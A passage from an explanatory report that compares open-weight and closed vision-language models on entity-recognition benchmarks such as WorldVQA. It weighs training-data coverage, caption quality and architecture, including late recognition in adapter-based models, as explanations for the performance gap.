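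Models further down the list change places between the two tests. The largest Qwen3-VL was 5.5 points ahead of GPT-5.2 on SimpleVQA and 4.5 points behind it on WorldVQA. It trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 12 points on SimpleVQA and 24 on WorldVQA. Qwen3-VL probably did relatively better on SimpleVQA partly because that test includes reading and counting questions, which a model can answer without knowing the names of many rare things. Refusals to identify people may also have lowered GPT-5.2's SimpleVQA score.

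Smaller open-weight models also compare well with some closed models on SimpleVQA. In a second table, Qwen lists 61.7% for Qwen3.5-122B and 58.3% for Qwen3.5-35B, compared with 57.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 56.8% for GPT-5-mini. The last three are too close to rank. The Qwen team made both tables, and its choice of competitors may favor its own models, but the results don't support the idea that closed models are always ahead.

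By April 2026, newer closed models had not scored much higher. VentureBeat reported 72.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71.3% for Meta's Muse Spark, 61.1% for GPT-5.4 and 57.4% for Grok 4.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is slightly below the one Qwen reported for the older Gemini 3 Pro, so a difference of a point or so between tables means little. Muse Spark, which is closed (Willison, 2026, *Meta's new model is Muse Spark*), scored almost the same as Kimi K2.5 did in Qwen's table.

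WorldVQA shows a clearer lead for one closed model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the July 2026 model card for an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, gives scores on a variant called WorldVQA ForceAnswer. Claude Fable 5 scored 56.7%, Kimi K3 51.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 41.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 39.1% and GPT-5.5 38.5%. If the variant has about as many questions as the original, Fable's lead of nearly 6 points over Kimi K3 is too large to be chance. Kimi K3 was 9 points ahead of the next closed model. The table has no Gemini model, so the best closed score at the time may have been higher than Fable's. Moonshot has since released a newer model of the same size, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

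Kimi K3's 51.0% may not be comparable with the 46.3% that Kimi K2.5 scored in January. The name ForceAnswer suggests that models are not allowed to abstain, which by itself should change scores little. Kimi K2.5 left only 2% of the original questions unanswered, so guessing on those would have added about a point. But other settings may differ too. LLM Reference, a website that collects makers' published scores, lists 56.0% on WorldVQA for Kimi K2.6, which is older than Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is unlikely to be less accurate than its predecessor, so those two scores probably come from different versions of the test or different settings.

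The site's other entries are also hard to compare. ByteDance measured 53.0% for Seed2.1-Pro in its own evaluation, and Meta reported 49.4% for a model that used tools. Moonshot labels its vision scores when a model had tools, and the Kimi K3 score has no such label, so Meta's model may have had help that Kimi K3 did not. If its tools included image search, 49.4% would overstate the knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

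## The case that training data explains the gap

Suppose developers A and B build models of the same size and design. Developer A trains on thousands of photographs of Bichon Frises, most with captions that name the breed. Developer B has only a few dozen, most captioned "a white dog". Developer A's model will probably be much better at naming a Bichon Frise. According to the training-data explanation, makers of closed models are usually in A's position and makers of open-weight models in B's.

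One developer's training data can be better than another's in coverage, quality or both. Data with better coverage contains more entities or shows each one more often with its image and name. Data with better quality has texts that are more accurate, more specific and better matched to their images. A developer can have one advantage without the other. Improving coverage requires more photographs of more things, but a developer with poor captions can rewrite the ones it already has.

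### Coverage: models name what they have often seen

WorldVQA's harder questions tend to be about rarer things. Zhou and colleagues checked this by looking up how common each answer is in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, a large collection of web images and captions. When all five of their filter models answered a question correctly, the answer was usually among the most common terms. The fewer models that answered correctly, the rarer the answer tended to be. The trend is similar across subjects, although brands and famous people are somewhat more common at every level of difficulty.

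MetaCLIP's vocabulary shows only roughly how common a thing is on the web, not how often it appears in any tested model's training data. Rare things may also be harder to tell apart, since an obscure warbler looks more like other warblers than the Eiffel Tower looks like other towers.

*Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) separates rarity from visual difficulty much better, although the models it tested are now outdated. Ten models had to name what was in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open-weight model with public multimodal training data, correctly named 22.8% of the photographs. The best open-weight model scored 32.3%, and the three closed models scored between 39% and 54%. LLaVA's own vision encoder, a version of CLIP, scored 74.8% when it had to pick from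 a list of the 1,000 category names.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for where LLaVA lost the information. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the vectors in the model's last layer. The probe classified 77.1% of the images correctly, not far below the 85.2% that a similar classifier reached on the encoder's output. Most of the information needed to tell the categories apart had therefore reached the last layer, but the model did not turn it into the right words. When the researchers trained only the connector on labelled ImageNet photographs, LLaVA's accuracy rose to 85.7%. The encoder and the language backbone had not changed, so LLaVA had lacked training examples that paired such pictures with their names.

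The frequency counts support the training-data explanation. LLaVA correctly named 82.7% of images in categories that appeared more than 10,000 times in its training data, and 3.0% in categories that appeared fewer than 10 times. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76. The CLIP encoder's accuracy had no correlation with these counts, so the rare categories were not simply harder to see. LLaVA's correlation disappeared after the extra training.

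In the extra training examples, the presence of the category's name mattered much more than the form of the text around it. Zhang and colleagues also trained LLaVA on ordinary captions that GPT-4 had written with instructions to include the name. On a set of 102 kinds of flower, these captions raised accuracy from 5.9% to 92.0%, while direct questions and labels raised it to 97.6%.

Learning names also helped the model answer factual questions. On multiple-choice questions about the things in the photographs, LLaVA answered 38.0% correctly when shown the picture and 55.9% when given the name. Adding ImageNet to its original instruction data raised the picture score to 49.8%, about two thirds of the way to the score with names. Training on ImageNet alone lowered the picture score to 30.6%, apparently because the model lost other abilities.

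The 22.8% figure somewhat understates what LLaVA could recognise. An answer had to contain the exact category name, so "a dog" did not count for a picture of a particular breed. The researchers also had LLaVA choose the most probable of the 1,000 names, correcting for names that are probable whatever the picture shows. LLaVA then scored 47.6%, which closed about half of the gap with the encoder's 74.8%. The rest of the gap is harder to attribute to vague answers.

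### How much more data helps

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a regular relationship between frequency and performance. They took 4,029 concepts from standard tests and counted how often each appeared in both the image and the caption in five public datasets. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, including ten CLIP models. For the CLIP models, accuracy on a concept with n examples was approximately

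a + b × log₁₀(n)

where a and b depend on the model and the test. On this formula, going from 10 examples to 100 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The pattern survived when the researchers used a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test images. It also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

The same team built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Some of these models were trained on private datasets belonging to OpenAI and Google, so closed data did not remove the problem with rare concepts.

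Most of these results are correlations, but one later experiment directly changed how often models saw particular concepts in training. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports on CLIP-type models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. Showing a model rare concepts more often made it better at them than a standard model that had seen twice as many samples, with a negligible loss on common concepts. However, the test used ImageNet categories, and even the rare ones are well known compared with much of WorldVQA.

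Coverage in the training data also matters for recalling facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied text-only models. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the city where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, a large open-weight model of the time, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

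Kandpal and colleagues then trained a smaller model twice, once on a public text collection and once on the same collection with the documents relevant to a sample of questions removed. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the full collection. Removing the documents made little difference on questions that had only a few, because the first model also got most of those wrong. People who could read the background text did best on questions about the rarest facts, so rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves.

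In the best recent models, how often a text fact appears in training data now affects recall more than storage. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the article's text up to that point. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. When it answered questions without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones.

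Frequency therefore still affects Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, but mainly by changing how easily the model can retrieve a fact. Missing facts are a more plausible explanation for errors in smaller open-weight models. Google's Gemma 3 27B had not stored about 23% of the facts, although its size could explain that as well as its training data could. All the facts came from Wikipedia, which most developers train on, so the study does not show how models handle facts from more obscure sources.

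Naming things in pictures shows no sign of being equally close to saturation. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was 21 points better than the 4-billion version at describing a concept from its name, but less than 2 points better at recognising the concept in an image. Between the 4-billion and 27-billion versions of Gemma 3, description improved by about 29 points and recognition by about 11. If extra parameters help so little with recognition, a shortage of named images may be limiting the models. The vision encoder could also be responsible, since the two Qwen models have encoders of similar size (about 300 million and 400 million parameters).

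### How Qwen3-VL's developers chose entities

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes how the model's developers assembled training data about entities. They included more examples of famous entities than of obscure ones, aiming to give the model enough examples to learn the famous ones while keeping the range of entities broad.

The team also did something closer to the opposite in its general collection of captioned images, grouping them by visual similarity and adding material where the collection was thin. It does not give proportions for either method or compare models trained with and without them, so their effect on the final model is unknown.

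If Udandarao and colleagues' formula applies, sampling famous entities heavily is an inefficient way to increase the number of things a model can name. If the data contains 10,000 pictures of a famous landmark, doubling that number takes another 10,000. The same 10,000 pictures could double the examples for 1,000 rare entities that have 10 each, and each doubling should help about as much as the one for the landmark.

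There are still reasons to favour famous entities, since people ask about them more often and there may not be enough good pictures of obscure ones. The formula may also fail at very low counts, where a model might learn almost nothing from 20 examples. But the policy could help explain why the largest Qwen3-VL does much better on SimpleVQA than on WorldVQA, which deliberately includes many rare entities.

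### Quality: captions that lose the name

A model can train on thousands of photographs of Bichon Frises and still learn little about the breed if the captions are poor. Captions from the web are often ungrammatical, irrelevant or missing. Udandarao and colleagues found that in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset, the image and caption shared none of the tested concepts. Many developers therefore use another model to write new captions, which usually describe the visible scene more accurately. But if that model cannot identify the breed, it may replace "Bichon Frise" with "a white dog".

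The new caption then becomes the text that the multimodal model learns to predict. For a caption made of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, training adjusts the model's parameters to increase

Σ log P(tᵢ | image, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Training a model on an image of a Bichon captioned "a white dog" raises the probability of "white" and "dog" for that image. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so the probability of "Bichon" at the same point tends to fall. The model learns a description that is true but too vague to answer a question about the breed.

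Yu, Sun and colleagues (2023) documented this loss of names in *CapsFusion*. In one example, the original caption described a male Northern Cardinal feeding a fledgling, and the synthetic caption was "Two birds sitting on a tree branch." They traced the problem to the captioning model's training data. One source, Conceptual Captions, replaces names with general terms, so a caption about Justin Timberlake at a festival in Franklin, Tennessee, became one about a "pop artist" at a festival in "a city". A captioning model trained on such examples leaves out names, and so do the multimodal models trained on its captions.

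Testing only on a standard benchmark such as COCO can hide the damage done by synthetic captions. Yu and colleagues trained models on 10 million images with different captions and scored the models' output by its similarity to captions written by people. On COCO, which has everyday scenes and mostly generic captions, models trained on synthetic captions scored much higher than those trained on the original web captions (102.5 against 75.1). On TextCaps, where good captions often use words that appear in the image, they scored slightly lower (42.3 against 46.4).

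To fix this, Yu and colleagues merged the two kinds of caption. They had ChatGPT combine a million pairs, taking names and other details from the web caption and sentence structure from the synthetic one, then trained an open-weight model to do the same at scale. Models trained on the merged captions scored higher on both tests than models trained on either original kind (107.7 on COCO and 56.3 on TextCaps), and they could again name well-known people and places.

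Other teams have since published large datasets built on the same idea. Awadalla, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *BLIP3-KALE*, released 218 million images whose synthetic captions include facts from the original web text. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes 100 million more, with captions that keep specific names from the web text. Its method raised the share of captions free of hallucination from 48.3% to 77.9%. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, about 22 million captions still contain an error. Keeping names also preserves any mistakes in the original text, so if a website labelled a photograph of a Maltese "Bichon Frise", the caption may name the wrong breed.

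The loss of names is therefore a good explanation for some weaknesses of open-weight models from around 2023 but a less convincing one for current models. The Qwen team gave its captioning model the original web text for each image, and the captions for its entity data identify the main entity. Since the largest Qwen3-VL still did poorly on WorldVQA, generic captions are probably not its main problem, unless this method often failed. It is also unclear whether closed models ever had an advantage here, because their makers may have used generic synthetic captions too.

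### Quality: training on answers the model does not know

Poor training texts can also teach a model to guess. Suppose an instruction-tuning example shows a small white dog and gives the answer "This is a Bichon Frise." If the model already associates such dogs with the name, the example teaches it to use that association. If not, the model can either memorise the name for this particular picture or learn to name some plausible breed whenever a user asks for one. Learning to do the latter produces factual hallucinations when the model is shown other breeds it cannot recognise.

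Imitating a stronger model could have the same effect on a larger scale. The stronger model answers confidently where it has the relevant knowledge, and a weaker model trained on those answers may learn the confidence without the knowledge, particularly if there are too few examples to teach the facts. Copying the stronger model's refusals would not fully solve this, because the two models have different gaps in their knowledge. This matters for the comparison with closed models because many strong open-weight models learn from the outputs of closed ones, as Clark and colleagues observed.

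The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it in multimodal models is mostly indirect. Calderon and colleagues, citing work on text models by Gekhman and colleagues (2024), mention that new knowledge in post-training may interfere with a model's use of what it learned earlier. Yu and colleagues give an example from an earlier method, in which a language model rewrote web captions without any information about the image. For a picture of a blackboard with a message to wedding guests, it produced a caption about a romantic photo of two people. A model trained on many such captions would learn to add likely details that the image does not show.

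Imitation probably doesn't explain much of the gap on WorldVQA, because closed models guess there too. Gemini 3 Pro left only 0.6% of the questions unanswered, and the largest Qwen3-VL answered all of them. Zhou and colleagues also asked models how confident they were. Qwen3-VL's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 69 percentage points on average, and Gemini's by 44. The difference in accuracy is enough to account for most of this difference in calibration, because a model that always claimed to be 95% sure would be off by about 72 points with Qwen3-VL's accuracy and 48 with Gemini's.

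A habit of guessing could help explain why an open-weight model makes more false claims than a closed one with similar accuracy, but not why an open-weight model would name fewer things correctly, because guessing never lowers accuracy.

### Does the data behind closed models cover more?

When a model does better on common things than on rare ones, this shows that frequency in its training data matters, but not that closed models have better data than open-weight ones. If all developers collected the same web pages, every model would still do worse on rare things, but data coverage would explain none of the gap between closed and open-weight models.

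Public datasets have similar contents. Kandpal and colleagues searched five text collections for documents relevant to a set of trivia questions, and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the collections in the number of documents per question. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between four image datasets in how often concepts appeared.

These correlations are weaker evidence against the coverage explanation than they seem. They show that the same things are common and rare in each dataset, but if one dataset had ten times as many examples of everything as another, the two would correlate perfectly and the larger would still have much better coverage. The image correlations are also poor evidence about names. One of the four datasets, Conceptual Captions, contains no proper nouns, yet its correlation with one of the others is 0.96. The concepts compared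 must therefore be mostly ordinary words such as "goldfish", and goldfish can be equally common in two datasets that differ greatly in how many named temples or phone models they include.

The frequency studies give a rough idea of how much the datasets would need to differ. BLOOM-176B gained about 10 points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. LLaVA-1.5 gained about 80 points between categories with fewer than 10 examples and those with more than 10,000, which is at most 27 points per tenfold increase. If WorldVQA scores rose at rates in this range, the closed models' average lead of 7 points would require two to five times as many examples of each entity. Kimi K2.5's 23-point lead over the largest Qwen3-VL would require 7 to 200 times as many.

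The smaller of these differences are quite possible. Kimi K2.5's joint training on images and text used about seven times as many tokens as Qwen3-VL's, although those tokens include a lot of plain text and the two models also differ in size and design. Google has YouTube and an image search engine, which could give it many named images that other developers lack. The calculation is crude, however, because it applies the differences between common and rare things in older models to new ones.

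Outsiders cannot check the training-data counts for closed models. Even in 2022, Kandpal and colleagues had to estimate document counts for OpenAI's GPT-3 by scaling up those from a public dataset. This secrecy makes the coverage explanation hard to refute, because a supporter can always say that the winning model's developer had more named images. They could say this of Google if Gemini 3 Pro beats Qwen3-VL, or of Moonshot if the open-weight Kimi K2.5 beats OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2.

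Outsiders can test one prediction of this explanation without seeing the training data. If closed models' training data has better coverage, their lead should be largest on questions about rare subjects, because both groups of models answer most questions about common subjects correctly. Zhou and colleagues have the data for this test but do not compare open-weight and closed models by how rare the subject is.

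*Beyond Questions* (2026) includes a small comparison of this kind for text, covering 600 entities in three groups of 200. It measures an entity's popularity by the number of statements about it in Wikidata. The table shows how much of each model's output was correct and how much of the reference information it covered.

| Popularity of entity | GPT-5.4: share correct | DeepSeek V3.2: share correct | GPT-5.4: share covered | DeepSeek V3.2: share covered |
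| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 75.7% | 51.2% | 24.2% | 26.4% |
| Middle | 74.5% | 51.0% | 28.5% | 27.7% |
| High | 79.2% | 63.0% | 38.7% | 36.2% |

The closed GPT-5.4 was 16 points more likely to be correct than the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 on popular entities, and about 24 points more likely on the others. However, DeepSeek covered as much of the reference information about the least popular entities as GPT-5.4 did. It seems to have had about as much information and to have added more false claims. Although the coverage explanation also predicts a wider gap on less popular entities, these results better fit the idea that GPT-5.4 makes fewer claims when its confidence is low. Another open-weight model, Llama 4 Scout, covered less than 10% of the reference information at every level of popularity, so a shortage of rare entities in its data cannot be the main reason for its low score.

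Two models are not enough to establish whether training data explains the gap, and the result may not carry over to images, where differences in coverage could be larger. A more direct test is to change the training data while keeping the rest of the model the same, which researchers can do only with models they train themselves.

### When better quality means less coverage

Improving a dataset's quality can reduce its coverage, because developers often do it by removing material. In an extreme case, Conceptual Captions replaced names to make its captions cleaner and easier to learn from, so it contains no named people, places or products.

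Less drastic filters may have similar effects. The Qwen team removed duplicates from its captioned images by comparing only the rewritten captions, which could discard pictures of different things. If the captioning model described two rare species of warbler as "a small brown bird on a branch", the filter would treat the pictures as duplicates, and the model might never be trained on one of the species. Captions that keep the names would largely prevent this.

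The team also excluded advertisements and promotional pages from its collection of web documents that mix text and images. These pages are often repetitive and exaggerated, but they also show products and logos next to their names. Excluding them might be one reason the largest Qwen3-VL trailed the much older GPT-4o on WorldVQA's questions about brands, but nobody has tested this.

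## The case that architecture explains the gap

Ashok and colleagues found that a model can recognise something in a picture but fail to retrieve a fact about it that the model recalls when given its name. If designs that cause this failure are more common among open-weight models than closed ones, architecture could explain part of the gap.

### Three designs

In an adapter-based model, the image and the question enter the backbone as one sequence, which Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write as

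p₁, …, pₙ, e₁, …, eₘ

where p₁, …, pₙ are the image vectors from the connector and e₁, …, eₘ are the word vectors of the question. The image vectors then pass through every layer of the backbone alongside the words. The LLaVA, Pixtral and Qwen-VL models work this way.

In a cross-attention model, such as Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, the image vectors stay outside the sequence of word vectors, and each word position gets information from them through extra cross-attention blocks in the backbone.

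The label "native" describes how developers train a model, not how they connect its parts. Venhoff and colleagues class Google's open-weight Gemma 3 as native, but the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate vision encoder whose parameters stayed fixed while the rest of the model trained. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) calls the same model adapter-based, while noting that its language part processed images throughout training. A few native models have no vision encoder. For example, the 12-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) takes in raw image patches through a simple projection.

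Comparing adapter-based models with native ones is therefore partly a comparison of how much they trained on images, which is a difference in data.

### How a picture can miss the facts

In each layer of a language backbone, attention moves information between positions in the sequence, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Earlier studies of text models found that they retrieve a fact in two stages. When a question contains the words "Perito Moreno Glacier", the MLPs in the early layers add related facts, such as "Argentina", to the vectors at those words. In the middle and late layers, attention at the last position extracts the fact that answers the question.

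The layers run once, in order. If a model does not identify a pictured glacier as Perito Moreno until layer 18, the early MLPs have already run on vectors that did not identify it. The model therefore never adds "Argentina", though it would have retrieved it from the glacier's name. Venhoff and colleagues argue that this is why many models recall facts less well from pictures than from text.

### Fourteen models, with the picture and with the name

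To measure the loss, Venhoff and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 15,000 questions about things pictured on Wikipedia, such as who invented the object shown. They skipped a question for any model that could not first name the thing pictured, so that recognition failures would not count. Once a model had answered 1,000 questions, they gave the same questions to its original text-only backbone, with the name in place of the picture. Native models have no separate backbone, so they answered both versions themselves.

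The last two columns show a second run in which the models reasoned in words before answering. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Design | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Adapter | 41 | 24 | 45 | 30 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
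| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Adapter | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Pixtral-12B | Adapter | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Cross-attention | 36 | 31 | 42 | 40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Native | 75 | 71 | 79 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Native | 66 | 63 | 70 | 70 |
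| GPT-4o | Native | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Native | 46 | 46 | 53 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Native | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |

Without reasoning, 11 of the 14 models did worse with the picture than with the name. The four LLaVA models lost between 11 and 18 points, while no native model lost more than 4 and Gemma 3 lost nothing. Some of the small losses may be due to chance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 2-point loss, for example, would be statistically significant only if the picture and the name led to different results on fewer than about 10% of the questions.

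Each model answered its own set of 1,000 questions, so the table supports comparisons only within a row and does not show which model knows the most. A model that recognises more obscure things also has to answer questions about them, and those are probably harder.

Even within a row, the loss could come from the backbone forgetting some facts, because LLaVA's developers changed its parameters when they trained it on images. An earlier study, *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), suggests that forgetting is not the main cause. In that study, the same multimodal model answered both versions of each question, again only about things it had identified. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 45.3% with the name and 27.6% with the picture.

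The loss does not separate closed models from open-weight ones. Among the closed models, GPT-4o lost 4 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 3. Among the open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick lost 4, Gemma 3 lost none, and the larger Qwen2.5-VL gained 4. Late recognition is also a poor explanation for the gap on WorldVQA, because that benchmark asks only for the name of the thing shown, and Venhoff and colleagues' account is about what goes wrong after a model can name it.

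### Evidence from inside the models

Venhoff and colleagues used three techniques to find out where five of the open-weight models retrieve facts.

Attribution patching estimates how much each part of a model contributes to an answer. The researchers took 100 questions that a model answered correctly and added random noise to the vectors for the name or the picture, which spoiled the answer. They then estimated how far the prediction would recover if one part of one layer produced its original output again. At each position, the score for that part is

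| g · (h_clean − h_noisy) |

where h is the part's output with and without the noise, and g measures how strongly the prediction depends on that output. In the text-only backbones, two places had high scores: the early layers at the name, and the middle-to-late layers at the last position. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the same two places when they saw a picture. In the three LLaVA models tested, only the second was active.

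Activation patching tests a cause directly by copying part of one model's computation into another. For each LLaVA model, the team took 100 questions that it answered incorrectly when shown a picture but that its text-only backbone answered correctly when given the subject's name. They copied the backbone's early MLP outputs for the name into LLaVA's early layers while it processed the picture. On average, LLaVA then answered 35% of these questions correctly. Copying the same outputs to randomly chosen positions corrected 16%. Back-patching, which moves LLaVA's own later image vectors back into earlier layers, corrected 13%.

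This result shows that LLaVA can use the missing information when it arrives in the early layers. It is weaker evidence that the missing information caused the original errors. The copied outputs come from a model that answers correctly, so they may carry the answer with them, which could be why even random placement helped. The comparison with random placement is also not entirely fair, because the method chose the position that most favoured the backbone's answer, which was correct on every test question. In addition, the 35% comes from the best of several ranges of layers.

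Layer probes are simple classifiers like the one that Zhang and colleagues trained on LLaVA's last layer, but with a separate one for each layer. These probes were trained to identify which of 50 everyday categories a picture showed. In the LLaVA models, their accuracy was low in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was high throughout. However, the probes used the vectors at the question's words, not those at the picture, so low accuracy in an early layer could mean that the model had already recognised what the picture showed but had not yet moved that information to the question.

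### Design or amount of training

Qwen2.5-VL's results are hard to explain by architecture. It is adapter-based, like LLaVA, but the 72-billion-parameter version did slightly better when shown pictures than its backbone did when given names. Venhoff and colleagues credit this to its multimodal training, which used more than 4 trillion tokens. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows a LLaVA-style recipe with 595,000 captioned images and 665,000 instruction examples. Even at 1,000 tokens per example, that is about 3,000 times fewer tokens than Qwen2.5-VL used.

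If enough training removes the problem without a design change, LLaVA's problem seems to be too little training, not the use of adapters. The design may still affect how much training is needed.

Architecture also does not predict the results on a related task. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compares models' answers to questions given as text with their answers to the same questions shown as images. The encoder-free NEO-9B scored 31 points lower on the image versions. Of two adapter-based models, LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 25.5 points lower and Qwen2.5-VL-7B only 2.7.

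The designs of closed models are hard to determine. Venhoff and colleagues class GPT-4o and Gemini as native, but the makers disclose little about how these models process images. Outsiders also cannot run patching or probes on them, so all the evidence from inside models comes from open-weight ones.

### Other tests of late recognition

Several teams have confirmed that models process things more slowly when they are pictured than when they are named, but the teams disagree about how general the delay is and what effect it has.

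Cohen and colleagues found a delay in LLaVA-1.5-7B by swapping its image vectors for those of a different picture partway through the layers. Up to about layer 20 of 32, the swap changed the name the model gave. After that, it had no effect, because the identity had already moved to later positions. When asked for a pictured person's spouse or parent, the model often named the person in the picture instead. Cohen and colleagues suggest that too few layers are left to look up a fact, whereas Venhoff and colleagues think the model has passed the specific layers that supply it. The patching results favour the second explanation, since patching recovered answers without giving the model more layers, but the weaknesses of that experiment apply here too.

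Nikankin and colleagues compared image vectors with the vectors for equivalent text in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B. In all three, the two became similar only in later layers. Back-patching, which inserts later-layer image vectors into earlier layers, closed 32% of the gap between picture and text accuracy across five tasks, but it improved factual recall by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. If late recognition were the main obstacle to recall in these models, back-patching should have helped more. The Gemma 3 result also conflicts with that of Venhoff and colleagues, whose probes found early recognition in the same model, although the two teams measured different things.

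Whether recognition looks late depends partly on how it is measured. Venhoff and colleagues found that the image vectors entering LLaVA's backbone have almost nothing in common with its word vectors. Krojer and colleagues instead compared image vectors with the vectors of words inside whole sentences, in 15 models. With this method, an average of 68% of the image vectors had a meaning that fitted the picture, against 24% to 32% with two older methods. The result held even before the first layer, where the closest matches for the image vectors were word vectors from around layers 8 to 16 of a text model.

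That result is compatible with late recognition. A vector that already resembles those in the middle layers may not activate the early MLPs, which learned to respond to early-layer representations of names. The meanings Krojer and colleagues found were also general, such as "clocks" for part of a tower, and recognising a clock is much easier than recognising a particular tower. They did not test whether these meanings affect a model's answers.

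Kravets and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's vectors into features with labels such as "dog". In models built on Gemma 2, the image vectors matched the features used for text only in the last layers, as *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) had reported. In a model built on Llama 3.1-8B, they did not match in any layer. LLaVA-MORE has the same backbone and can still identify things in pictures, so recognition cannot require a match with text features. Kravets and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that produced a match from the first layer on. Adding this term would be a good way to test whether an earlier match improves recall, but their benchmarks covered general visual abilities rather than recall.

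The most direct follow-up is *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* by Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026). They gave models a false statement about something, such as the wrong country for a building, and then asked about it by name or by picture. Gemma 3 12B answered with the country it had learned in training 2% of the time when the question named the building, and 83% of the time when it showed a picture. With a name, the early layers incorporated the false statement and suppressed the stored fact. With a picture, the model identified the building too late for this suppression to happen, so the early MLPs retrieved the fact as usual.

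These newer models are slow to recognize the subject of a picture, but they still do so early enough to retrieve facts about it, at least for the questions tested, all of which the models could normally answer. The delay can cause a different kind of error. When a search tool supplies a correction to an outdated fact, the model may not use the correction if the subject appears in a picture. Gemma 3 27B showed almost no such effect, even though it has the same encoder as the 12B model.

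*GraphSeer* (2026) tested a recent open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on two sets of 500 difficult questions. The model answered 6% and 11% correctly from photographs, and 8% and 14% when the question named the subject. The differences are small and could be due to chance. They may also reflect recognition failures, because the model could name the subject in fewer than half of the photographs.

Slow retrieval of stored facts may be only part of a wider difficulty with pictures. In one task, Ashok and colleagues had models add or multiply using a handwritten digit, as in "5 + 17", which doesn't require recalling a fact about a rare entity. The models were right 98.7% of the time when the digit was in the text but 31.3% when it was only in the image, even though they had identified the digits correctly.

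### Writing the name first

If late recognition is the problem, a model should do better when it writes down the name before answering, because the early layers can then process the name like any other word in the text. Most models did improve when they were first asked to describe the picture and identify its subject. Pixtral-Large's loss shrank from 12 points to 1, and the losses for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash disappeared.

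The LLaVA results fit less well. These models had the largest losses, but reasoning closed half of the gap in only one, LLaVA-1.5-13B. LLaVA-MORE stayed 18 points behind its backbone, and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell further behind. Venhoff and colleagues note that the 7B model's reasoning was often poorly structured, so this may show only that weak models reason badly.

Reasoning also helped where there was little loss to recover. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points when answering from pictures and finished 8 points ahead of its backbone. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than getting the name into the text. Calderon and colleagues' results on stored facts suggest that reasoning may make facts easier to retrieve in general.

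Many current models reason before they answer, so late recognition probably matters less for them than it did for LLaVA.

### The encoder as a bottleneck

An encoder can also lose detail that a model needs to recognise something. If the encoder blurs the wing pattern that distinguishes two species of warbler, later layers cannot restore the pattern.

Resolution is the simplest case. Suppose a bird is 400 pixels wide in a square photograph 4,000 pixels across. LLaVA-1.5's encoder shrinks the photograph to 336 pixels across, which leaves the bird about 34 pixels wide. Gemma 3's encoder works at 896 pixels, which leaves the bird about 90 pixels wide. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* acknowledges that small objects can disappear at this size, and addresses this by cutting large images into crops and encoding each one separately. Other recent open-weight models use lower resolutions. For example,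 InternVL3's encoder takes 448-pixel inputs, according to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026).

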